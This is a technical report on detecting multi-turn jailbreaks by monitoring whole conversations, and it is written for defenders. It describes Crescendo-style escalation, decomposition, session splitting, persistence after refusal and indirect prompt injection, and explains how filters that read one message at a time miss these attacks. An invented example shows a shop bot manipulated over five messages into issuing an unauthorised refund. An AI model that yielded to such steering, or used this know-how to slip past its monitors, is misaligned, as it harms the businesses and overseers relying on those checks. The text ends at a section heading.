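# Detecting Manipulation of Language Models by Analysing Whole Conversations

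## Conversations, turns and manipulation

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to text, and most people use them as chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and the companies that deploy them add their own rules. For example, a bank's assistant must not read out account numbers to a stranger, and a shop's assistant must not pay refunds that the returns policy rules out. Security researchers call an attempt to get past such rules a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks use a single cleverly worded message, while others are spread over many messages. Each of these messages can look harmless alone, so a filter that checks them one at a time can let them all through.

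Developers have responded with monitors that read whole conversations. A monitor is a system, separate from the main model, that reads messages and can flag or block them. These monitors raise false alarms because innocent conversations also change subject, grow more specific and return to questions the model declined to answer. They also require someone to store earlier messages, which affects the user's privacy.

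### How a chat deployment works

A turn is one message from the user or the model. A session is one continuous conversation with all its turns in order. Some papers count a user's message and the reply as a single turn; in this report, such a pair is called an exchange.

The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. When a customer sends a fifth message, the application resends all the earlier messages followed by the new one, and the model generates its reply from the whole text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, calls the interface stateless for this reason, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the application only has to send the new message. The reply still depends on the earlier turns, and OpenAI still charges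 for the earlier messages in a chain as input.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, write the process down compactly. Let $q_t$ be the user's message in exchange $t$, $r_t$ the reply, $H_{t-1}$ the history up to that point and $\mathcal{V}$ the model. Then

$$r_t \sim \mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}.$$

The history $H_t$ includes the model's own replies, so a concession the model makes in one exchange is part of the input for every later exchange.

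### Filters that read one message

Many safety filters examine much less text than the model does. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of the filters known as guardrails, describes them as a layer that checks the user's input before it reaches the model or the model's output before it reaches the user. Some guardrails examine single words, some a whole prompt or reply, and some the entire conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) found that most judge each exchange in isolation, though it names several deployed systems that now use the surrounding conversation. Judging the latest message alone assumes, as *DeepContext* (2026) states, that the message contains enough information to decide whether it is safe.

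There are decent practical reasons for the habit. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business published in March 2026, gives the example of a shop that has forbidden its chatbot to discuss bananas. A customer asks for bananas, gets a refusal, and then asks to book a flight. If the filter rechecks the full history on every turn, it finds "bananas" again and blocks the flight request too. Rechecking old messages also adds expense and delay. AWS therefore advises developers to start by checking only the newest message and adjust from there, though it acknowledges that some attacks span several turns.

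In other systems, checking only the latest message is an optional setting or an oversight. The guardrail described in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* assesses all the messages by default, but developers can limit it to the latest one. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that does this, and its documentation recommends using it for speed and cost. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an entry in the issue tracker for the web publishing system Drupal, describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but test only the final message.

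### A refund in five messages

Manipulation here means steering a model over several turns towards output or actions that its rules forbid. This can happen without any single message being alarming, as the following invented example shows.

A shop's assistant bot is allowed to issue refunds within 30 days of purchase, or later if a manager has approved an exception. A filter gives each customer message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. A customer who bought a kettle ten weeks ago begins by asking how returns work. The filter scores the question 0.02, and the bot explains the rule. The customer asks whether managers ever make exceptions (0.04), and the bot answers that they sometimes do for faulty goods. The customer then describes a fault in the kettle and asks if this sounds like the kind of case managers approve (0.05). The bot agrees that it does.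 The customer asks for a short note saying so for the file (0.08), and the bot writes a paragraph stating that the case meets the conditions for an exception. In the fifth message, the customer thanks the bot and asks it to send the money to their card now that the exception is on file (0.15), and the bot issues the refund.

The highest score is 0.15, and the filter has not malfunctioned. If a manager really had approved an exception, the customer might write the same fifth message, and it would be wrong to block them. Here, however, the history contains no manager, only the bot's own note in place of an approval.

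The customer might even have honestly mistaken the note for a decision. A monitor has only the text to go on, and either way the shop has paid an unauthorised refund.

*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a close parallel at Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. A caller tells the agent that a supervisor has already verified the caller's identity, and asks for the full social security number on file. Two of Parloa's three filter layers check one message at a time and find nothing wrong, although the call history contains no verification. Parloa met the same kind of false claim in a test where it deliberately attacked an agent for debt collection and payments.

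Mishra and colleagues have a formal definition that fits the kettle. They call the phenomenon conversational risk accumulation. A session $S$ made up of exchanges $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is a case of it if the session as a whole violates a policy, if every exchange scores below the filter's threshold when judged alone, and if some scoring function $G$ that also reads the history does cross a threshold:

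$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole session, $g$ is the score of a single exchange, and $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the two thresholds. The requirement on $G$ is weak, because a function that returned 1 for every conversation would meet it while also flagging every honest customer. A useful $G$ must cross $\theta$ on the kettle conversation and stay below it when a manager really did approve the refund. The requirement on $g$ makes the class depend on the message filter, since a better filter leaves fewer sessions in it. Manipulation in the wider sense used here also covers sessions in which a single message reveals the attempt.

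### Two other senses of the word

Writers on AI also use "manipulation" for what a model does to its user, as when a companion chatbot exploits someone's loneliness to keep them talking. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices of this kind, and Chinese rules on humanlike chat services address manipulating users' emotions and making them dependent.

In another use, the victim is a third person whom the user wants the model's help to manipulate. For *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) built a test of 1,000 five-exchange conversations about personal relationships. In half of them the user is trying to deceive, isolate or exploit somebody, and in the other half the user may be the target of such treatment and wants advice. The two halves cover similar subjects, but the model should refuse the attackers and help the potential victims. Without special protection, eight models gave harmful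 assistance in 79% of the attackers' conversations on average. A general safety instruction reduced this to 53%, and HRGuard, which checks both the requests and the replies as the conversation develops, reduced it to zero. In the main experiment, however, HRGuard was given labels identifying the attackers, and the potential victims bypassed it, so the zero does not measure how well it can tell the two apart.

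These conversations can also involve manipulation of the model, because a user who wants help deceiving a partner may work up to the request gradually.

### Patterns of attack

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) collected 48,339 manipulative conversations to train a detector for the security company Zscaler. They sorted the conversations by strategy, but the group sizes reflect which datasets existed and what the team generated, so they are a poor guide to how often real users try each strategy.

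About half the collection relies on legitimising frames, in which the user presents the request as journalism, scholarship or fiction. Each turn may look acceptable until one sees where the conversation is heading. Real journalists and novelists write the same kind of sentences, so these conversations are hard to flag fairly.

Escalation, a sequence of requests in which each goes slightly further than the last, accounts for another 31%. Hu and colleagues distinguish short conversations that are already somewhat harmful at the start from longer ones, of 6 to 34 turns, that open on a harmless subject and move away from it. The longer kind involves topic drift, a change in a conversation's subject over time. Drift alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since ordinary conversations also change subject. It can also be hard to identify the turn at which a deliberately steered conversation became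 harmful.

The best-known example of escalation is Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) developed at Microsoft and described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts with a general question related to the forbidden task and builds each later request on the model's previous answer, so the user's own messages contain little for a filter to catch. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They tried ten tasks by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts at each, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although in two of these a filter on Google's service caught the output afterwards. Those models are now long out of date, so the result doesn't measure how current ones would fare. It did show a gap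 in testing at the time, which Russinovich and colleagues said looked only at single-turn jailbreaks.

*THRD* (2026) lists several later methods that automate or extend the idea, and Crescendo remains a standard test. *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, used it to generate adversarial conversations of up to eight exchanges. It is less certain why Crescendo works. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined models' internal activity and found that, by the end of a Crescendo conversation, the models represented harmful replies more like benign text than harmful text. This suggests that the conversation history changes how a model represents its own output.

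Persistence after refusal, in which the user rewords a refused request until the model complies, makes up about 10% of the Zscaler collection. A filter that reads only the newest message has no record of the refusal. A monitor with that record still has to allow for people who try again because the model refused a reasonable question by mistake.

With decomposition, at 4%, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Li and colleagues note that the user can also spread the requests across separate sessions, so even a complete transcript of one session may show nothing wrong, and the monitor needs a wider observation scope (the amount of traffic it can examine at once).

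Some conversations contain a single adversarial turn after many innocent ones. This reverses the usual difficulty, because a message filter has a fair chance of catching the turn, while a monitor that averages over the whole conversation may dilute it. In related cases, a harmless discussion ends with a request to recast everything so far in a harmful form, and the last message makes sense only together with the earlier ones.

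Instructions can also arrive through tools or documents. A model that reads web pages, emails or files adds their text to its conversation history, and an outsider may have planted commands in that text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user may be innocent, so the person steering the model is not always a participant in the conversation. Filters can miss the planted text. According to AWS's documentation, for example, a guardrail attached to a Converse request does not evaluate the results that tools return.

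Real attacks mix these patterns. The kettle customer escalated, then relied on an approval that did not exist. Li and colleagues sorted 45 published attack methods under their own scheme. Although each method could have several labels, their two reviewers, working independently, agreed on only 40 of the 45.

### Measuring a detector

To measure a detector, researchers run it on conversations whose correct labels they already know and count the four possible outcomes. Hu and colleagues tested theirs on 14,038 conversations. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

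| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Innocent | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |
| Total | 5,622 | 8,416 | 14,038 |

Recall, the share of manipulative conversations that the detector flags, is 92.1% (5,391 of 5,856). Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, is 95.9% (5,391 of 5,622). The false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations that the detector flags, is 2.8% (231 of 8,182). Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve the same 231 mistakes, but they divide by different totals. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are manipulative, which is 42% in this test.

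F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which comes to 0.939 here. It drops sharply if either measure is poor. A detector that flagged every conversation in the test would have perfect recall and a precision of 42%, for an F1 of 0.59. The 7,951 innocent conversations that the detector correctly left alone do not enter into F1 at all, so a high F1 does not by itself tell a shop how many honest customers it will annoy.

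All these figures are for one threshold, the score at which the detector flags a conversation. Hu and colleagues' detector estimates the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak and flags it at 0.5 or above. Raising the threshold never adds flags, so recall and the false-positive rate either fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but not always.

Comparing papers requires checking what each one counts. Wang and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate over single queries and Hu and colleagues over conversations, and 2.8% of conversations is not the same as 2.8% of messages. Datasets also differ in which conversations they label manipulative. Hu and colleagues' training data labels a conversation manipulative only if the manipulation worked and the model produced something harmful, whereas other datasets include failed attempts. If the shop's bot had refused at the fifth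 message, the kettle conversation would count as innocent under Hu and colleagues' rule but as an attack under the other.

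## How much of a conversation a monitor needs to see

The filter in the refund example had a narrow observation scope because it read one message at a time. A wider scope costs more, adds delay and requires storing older messages, so it matters how much of the conversation the monitor needs.

### Three observation scopes

Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of monitoring in their review of multi-turn jailbreaks. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the current reply or their immediate context. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one session. A cross-session monitor can link several sessions, or several branches of one conversation, and analyse them together. A branch arises when someone goes back to an earlier point and continues differently.

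These definitions cover only what the monitor has access to, so a session-level monitor could reread the transcript at every turn or carry forward a compact conversation state, such as a running score.

Li and colleagues then sort attacks by how the attacker organises harmful intent, and match each kind of organisation to a scope:

| Organisation of intent | What the attacker does | Scope required |
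|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier turns to build a context in which the final request seems reasonable | Session |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps one goal and plans or revises the route towards it | Usually session |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and lets the results of one guide the others | Cross-session |
| Session splitting | Divides the goal among isolated sessions and combines the outputs elsewhere | Cross-session |

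An attack can belong to more than one of these categories. Crescendo, for example, counts as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. Decomposition counts as escalation if it happens within one conversation and as session splitting if it is spread across several.

Li and colleagues coded 28 of the 45 published methods in the review as requiring session-level scope and 11 as requiring cross-session scope (eight that branch and three that split). The remaining six need only turn-level scope, so even some attacks that take many turns can be detected from a single message. These counts cover methods in the research literature and are little evidence of what ordinary users try.

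Li and colleagues assigned the scopes by studying how each method works, not by testing monitors of different scopes against the attacks. They ran no experiments on branching or splitting because they found no implementations suited to a controlled comparison, so the argument for cross-session scope is based only on reasoning. That argument is convincing when every piece of a split request looks harmless, but a real fragment may look odd enough to notice. A cross-session monitor also needs stored records of past sessions and a way to tell which ones belong together.

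### The argument for reading the whole session

The argument for session-level monitoring is that a user can spread a harmful purpose over several turns, so that no single turn contains enough evidence of it. A monitor that judges each turn separately must therefore either miss some attacks or flag many innocent turns to catch them.

The refund conversation shows that users can spread a purpose over several turns. Whether a single turn then carries enough evidence of that purpose depends on the detector, and a crude one may find nothing. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a system that scans each message for suspicious phrases and combines the scores over the conversation. It caught none of the attacks in a collection of Crescendo-style conversations. The wording of these attacks is deliberately innocuous, so every message scored zero and no method of combining the scores could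 have helped.

Better evidence comes from inside the models. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they processed attacks and innocent dialogues. They measured how well this activity separated the two groups using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Separation was best with the full history and generally got worse when they removed the history or squeezed it into a single message. It also improved from early turns to late ones. Husieva and Alvarez suggest late messages may simply be more explicit, in which case the last message carries a fair amount of evidence by itself. They studied representations and did not build a monitor.

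Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that more conversation history can make a detector perform worse. They adapted GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts, which calculates how training a model to comply with a text would change the model's parameters and compares that change with the one that unsafe requests typically produce. They applied it to windows of one or more user messages and gave each conversation the score of its highest-scoring window. The test set contained 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 innocent conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. Windows of a single message worked best, and performance declined as the windows grew. They attribute the decline to innocent messages diluting the signal from the harmful one.

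These 537 attacks come from the MHJ collection, which Li and colleagues list among the methods that require cross-session scope. But a detector reading one message at a time could tell many of them from ordinary chat. The scope in their table is therefore better read as how much a monitor must see to understand an attack fully, rather than the minimum it needs to notice one.

Crescendo gave the opposite result. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the detector did no better than chance with single-message windows (AUC 0.50), and with longer windows it ranked the attacks below innocent conversations. It read only the user's messages, but Crescendo builds on what the model has written, so a session-level monitor probably needs the replies as well.

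A monitor may not need to see every earlier message in a conversation. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that about half of the messages in a successful attack were enough, on average, to reach the same point in a new conversation.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

In the extreme case, a customer with a real approval could send the same fifth message as the kettle customer. A monitor that reads only this message has to give both customers the same score, however capable it is, so it can only flag both or neither.

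The shop could lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.15, which would catch the kettle customer but also flag every innocent message that scores 0.15 or more. If 1% of innocent messages score that high, independently of one another, an honest customer who sends ten messages has a 9.6% chance ($1 - 0.99^{10}$) of being stopped at least once.

Most attacks are not word-for-word copies of innocent conversations, so how bad the trade-off gets is an empirical question. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested it directly by running one detector twice on the same 896 conversations, first on the current user message alone and then on all the user's messages so far. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

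| | Current message only | All user messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent conversations flagged | 168 of 328 (51.2%) | 72 of 328 (22.0%) |
| Attacks missed | 36 of 568 (6.3%) | 24 of 568 (4.2%) |

Both kinds of error fell, as the argument implies. However, the test favours a detector that sees the whole history. The attacks use word-substitution ciphers and spread the instructions over several turns, so a single message is often just a fragment. Qiu and Li had also set the detector's threshold on complete prompts, and the accumulated history resembles a complete prompt more than a single message does. A false-alarm rate of 22% is still far too high for most businesses, although nearly half the innocent conversations were designed to contain harmful vocabulary.

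*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) reports mixed results from giving detectors the whole conversation. It tests detectors trained only on single messages on 2,400 multi-turn conversations. One version of its own detector missed 12% of the attacks and flagged 86% of the innocent conversations when it judged each turn separately and flagged a conversation if any turn looked malicious. When given the entire conversation, it missed 23% of the attacks and flagged 59% of the innocent conversations. Google's ShieldGemma also missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms when given the entire conversation. Qiu and Li's detector improved on both measures but neither of these did, so seeing more of the conversation seems to help only if the detector can make use of it.

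### Organised attacks or repeated attempts

Yang and colleagues (2025) have an argument that undermines the premise about spreading intent. According to Corll, they found that multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded more than 70% of the time against models with defences against single-turn attacks, but that the extra turns were roughly equivalent to trying a single-turn attack again and again. Success after $k$ attempts followed the curve

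$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck},$$

which climbs quickly at first and then levels off at $A$.

Plain repetition can produce a curve like this. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is the same formula with $A = B = 1$ and $c = -\ln(1-p)$. With $p = 0.2$, success rises from 20% after one attempt to 67% after five and 89% after ten. A ceiling below 1 would mean that some requests never work. The curve alone is weak evidence of repetition, because a carefully built conversation could also become more effective with length and then level off.

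If Yang and colleagues are right, a turn-level monitor should do better than the session-level argument implies, because every attempt contains the whole request and gives the monitor another chance to catch it. The conversation history would still help, mainly by showing the repetition. But if a user opened a new chat for each attempt, that evidence would be spread across several sessions.

Li and colleagues tested whether a conversation's organisation matters more than its length. In one experiment, they put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: directly, by retrying up to ten times in the same conversation with minor rewording after refusals, and with FITD, an automated escalation method based on the foot-in-the-door effect. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each attack had succeeded. The last column below gives the calculated success rate for ten independent attempts,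 each with the direct request's chance of working.

| Target model | Direct request | Retries in one conversation | Escalation | Ten independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Escalation beat retrying by a wide margin on all four models. The models are old, but the comparison still shows that an organised sequence of messages achieves much more than repeating a request in the same chat.

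The calculated column shows why this doesn't refute Yang and colleagues. Ten independent attempts could in principle do about as well as escalation, or better. Li and colleagues' retries did much worse. The earlier refusals stayed in the conversation, which may have made the model more likely to refuse again, or the requests may have differed greatly in difficulty. If GPT-4o always complied with the same 12 requests and always refused the other 88, a thousand fresh attempts would succeed on no more requests than one attempt. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not include fresh attempts in new conversations.

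A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied the order. Before putting each of 50 harmful questions to seven models, Li and colleagues asked preparatory questions that grew steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in a mixed order. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded with 82% of the harmful questions when the preparatory questions grew more malicious, 46% when they stayed mild, and 48% when the order was mixed. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Mild questions worked as well as increasingly malicious ones on two of them, and the mixed order did on a third. On Qwen2, increasingly malicious questions succeeded with two more of the 50 harmful questions than mild ones did. Order matters for some models, but this result is much weaker than the one for escalation.

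They also compared three attackers with the same budget of seven exchanges and the same number of retries. Success against GPT-4o rose from 54% for the attacker with a fixed plan to 64% for the one that chose among several plans and 82% for the one that used a language model to revise its approach. The attackers differed in several respects, so the experiment does not show which differences raised the success rate.

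Both sides may be right about different attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five multi-turn methods with their original budgets of up to 50 interactions with the target, then with a common limit of ten interactions and no restarts. The success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, so a good part of their success had come from having more tries. The success rates of the other two, Crescendo and FITD, changed by less than eight points.

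Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the FITD figures. When they required three different judges to agree that an attack had worked, FITD's success rate fell from 71–93% to 12–25%. Li and colleagues used only one judge, though not the lenient one that FITD normally uses. It applied the same standard to all three conditions, but a judge that gives credit for partial answers could still favour escalation.

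Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks have mixed results. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which studies attacks by one AI agent on another, peak success rates in training were similar for single-turn (73%) and multi-turn (77%) attackers. *MultiBreak* (2026) found multi-turn attacks more effective for the same harmful aims, but it allowed only one attempt of each kind, so several single-turn attempts might have done as well. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) explains that if success at any of $N$ turns counts, the fair comparison is with a single-turn attacker who gets $N$ attempts.

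An experiment to settle the dispute would therefore compare a ten-exchange conversation with ten fresh single-turn attempts, using the same requests, attacker model and judges, and report the results for each request. Even this would only measure what makes attacks succeed, not how much of a conversation a monitor needs to see. Li and colleagues' experiment on order used one of the six methods they code as visible at turn level, so an attack can depend on careful organisation and still be detectable from one message.

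### Checking the replies instead

A simpler approach is to filter the model's replies. The user's messages may look innocent, but a successful attack has to end in a harmful reply, which the filter could block.

Showing a monitor only the last question and reply works better than one might expect. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) tests small classifiers that receive only this exchange. The smaller ones missed 42% of harmful cases overall and 51% of those involving decomposition, while a larger one, with 400 million parameters, missed 15% and 12%. None of them saw earlier turns, so much of the smaller classifiers' error was due to their quality rather than the missing context.

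One difficulty with relying on replies, which Sheta and Masoudi point out, is that someone may already have seen or copied a harmful reply by the time a monitor examines it. A filter that holds each reply until it has finished checking avoids this but adds some delay. The problem is more serious for agents, whose output can delete a file or send a payment before a monitor checks the reply.

In other cases, a monitor has no single harmful reply to find. With session splitting, each reply may be harmless, and the user combines the replies elsewhere. Replies can also become harmful gradually. *THRD*, a defence that examines both the conversation and the replies, is based on the observation that one partly helpful reply is rarely a full violation but can show where the conversation is heading.

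The refund conversation is the hardest case. The bot's last message confirms a refund, which is what it should write to a customer who qualifies for an exception. A filter needs the conversation history to distinguish a legitimate refund from one obtained by manipulation. Some classifiers use the preceding conversation to judge each reply, but that makes them session-level monitors.

### Averages in a mental-health audit

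An audit of chatbots gives another reason to doubt that whole conversations add much. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis. The model held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, each up to ten exchanges long. One automated judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was in each exchange, without reading the earlier ones. Another rated the conversation as a whole. The average exchange rating correlated closely with the whole-conversation rating (0.87). If detecting manipulation worked the same way, a monitor could score exchanges separately, average the scores and lose little information.

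The comparison applies only partly to manipulation monitoring, mainly because the judges were rating the chatbot. When a chatbot endorses a delusion, the problem is usually visible in that exchange. A monitor for manipulation often has to infer the user's goal, which a single turn may not reveal.

The correlation also comes from finished conversations, half of which lasted eight exchanges or more. Averaging that many ratings cancels much of the error in each one. Individual exchanges are harder to judge. Clinicians' ratings of them correlated at only 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the automated judge's. A monitor that has to decide at the third exchange has far fewer ratings to average, so more of the error remains.

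Differences between the chatbots probably raise the correlation too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1 on the ten-point scale of concern and the next best model about 3, so part of the correlation may come from telling safe chatbots from unsafe ones. But a company's monitor usually has to distinguish between conversations with the same chatbot.

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their exchange ratings cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply, but still conclude that the harm emerges across a conversation and that filters checking single responses largely miss it. Their experiments support the idea that earlier exchanges influence later replies. Concern rose as conversations went on, and replacing one worrying reply with a safer version made the chatbot's replies less worrying for at least the next five exchanges. But the close match between the two sets of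 ratings suggests that the bad replies were mostly recognisable where they occurred. This strengthens the case for detecting manipulation by checking single replies when the forbidden output is plainly harmful. It does not extend to the refund example, where the reply is wrong only because of what did not happen earlier.

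## Combining risk scores from successive turns

The simplest conversation state is a running score. The monitor scores each message for risk as it arrives and keeps a single number that combines the scores so far. This takes almost no computation, but someone has to choose how to combine the scores, and the most obvious rule, an average, has a serious weakness.

### Averages

Suppose a session has $n$ scored messages with risk scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the monitor gives each a positive weight $w_i$. The weighted average is

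$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

$A$ is at most the highest score, $m$, because every $s_i$ is at most $m$ and so the numerator is at most $m \sum_i w_i$. If all the scores equal $s$, then $A = s$, whatever the weights and however long the conversation. For example, twenty messages that score 0.5 each have the same average as one message that scores 0.5.

Corll proves the equal-score case for an average whose weights rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last. For the kettle conversation, with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15, this average is 0.078, about half the score of the last message alone. Corll also tested this average on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. Five attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

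The weakness is narrower than Corll suggests, however, because an average does respond to persistence. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5, but if only the last of four messages scores 0.5 and the others score zero, the average is 0.17. Corll writes that these two kinds of conversation get the same rating, but a threshold of 0.4 would catch the persistent attack and spare the isolated message. Corll reports no test with a lower threshold. An average still cannot distinguish two suspicious messages out of two from twenty out of twenty at any threshold, although twenty are usually much better evidence.

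A plain average also ignores the order of the scores, which makes it too lenient on conversations that get worse. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for grading the quality of chatbot dialogues, addresses this by giving recent turns more weight and adding a multiple of the slope of a straight line fitted through the scores. The multiple grows with the length of the conversation, since the same slope over more turns means a larger total change. A monitor could do the same with risk scores, and the result could exceed the highest single score. But four messages that score 0.5 each have a slope of zero, so the slope would add nothing when a user persists at a steady level of risk. An honest customer whose questions become more specific might also produce rising scores.

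### Running totals

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for noticing when an industrial process starts to go wrong. The monitor subtracts a fixed allowance $k$ from each new score $x_t$, adds the remainder to a running total $G$, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

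It raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a chosen level.

With an allowance of 0.10 and an alarm level of 0.60, a message that scores 0.30 adds 0.20 to the total. If all of a customer's messages score 0.30, the total reaches 0.60 and sets off the alarm at the third message. If only the first scores 0.30 and the rest score 0.05, the total rises to 0.20 and falls to zero over the next four messages. The floor at zero prevents a long innocent opening from delaying the alarm. Without it, twenty messages at 0.05 would take the total to −1.00, and setting off the alarm would then take eight messages at 0.30 instead of three.

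If the allowance equals the average score of innocent messages, the total rises by chance about as often as it falls. Because it cannot fall below zero, it eventually reaches any alarm level. With the numbers above, an honest customer whose messages are equally likely to score 0 or 0.20 sets off the alarm after 42 messages on average. Doubling the allowance to 0.20 removes these false alarms, but the customer who scores 0.30 every time then does not reach the alarm level until the sixth message.

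*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added CUSUM to a detector that calculates risk scores from a language model's internal activity. It accumulates the log-odds of each score $r$, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and sets the allowance to the average for innocent conversations. Removing CUSUM raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. In this system, accumulation mainly reduced false alarms, presumably because a single high score was less likely to trigger one. It also delayed warnings, which came an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied, compared with 1.49 without CUSUM. The two versions have different false-positive rates, so the comparison does not show which is the better detector.

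Bayesian updating starts from probabilities instead. The monitor begins with the odds that a conversation is manipulative ($M$) rather than innocent ($I$), and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each message. The ratio measures how much more often such a message occurs in manipulative conversations than in innocent ones:

$$\frac{P(M \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)}{P(I \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(I)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(x_i \mid M)}{P(x_i \mid I)}.$$

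Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a certain kind of message is four times as common in those conversations as in innocent ones. One such message raises the probability of manipulation from 0.1% to 0.4%, three raise it to 6%, and five to 51%. A message that is more common in innocent conversations lowers the probability.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formula is close to CUSUM without the floor. The missing floor matters because the formula treats each conversation as either manipulative from the start or innocent throughout. If twenty mild messages, each with a ratio of 0.8, come first, the same five suspicious messages raise the probability to only 1.2%. CUSUM is better suited to detecting a user who starts manipulating the model partway through a conversation.

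Both methods can overcount repeated evidence. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the messages are independent once we know which kind of conversation it is. A novelist working on a scene about a con artist may trigger the same pattern in every message for the same innocent reason. The first match is some evidence of manipulation, but later matches add very little, so their ratios should be close to 1. A monitor that assigns every match a ratio of 4 will put the probability of manipulation at 51% after five messages. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM detects changes as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but the classical result also assumes independent observations.

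### Is accumulation better than a threshold?

Multiplying likelihood ratios across turns makes it possible to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole conversation. In innocent conversations, the product of correctly estimated ratios has an expected value of 1 at every turn. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the product ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the conversation continues. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a similar sequential test to AI agents. It tracks the scores that a separate model gives to an agent's steps and raises an alarm when they suggest the final result will be wrong, while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the entire run.

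In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using complete, labelled conversations, so it accounts for the fact that longer conversations have more chances to trigger a false alarm. For example, given 99 innocent conversations and a target false-positive rate of 5%, one of their two methods for setting the threshold picks the most sensitive one that flags at most four of them. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average, provided that future conversations resemble those used to set the threshold.

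The simple monitor did about as well overall. In conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, one version of E-valuator caught the most failures, but the fixed threshold raised alarms earlier. Every monitor caught fewer than 80% of the failures. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the scores limits how well a monitor can perform.

This test probably understates how much accumulating scores would help a monitor that scores each message separately. The scores came from Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe), which received the whole conversation up to the current turn. Each score could therefore already reflect the earlier messages, and accumulating the scores counted some of the same evidence again.

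### Peak plus accumulation

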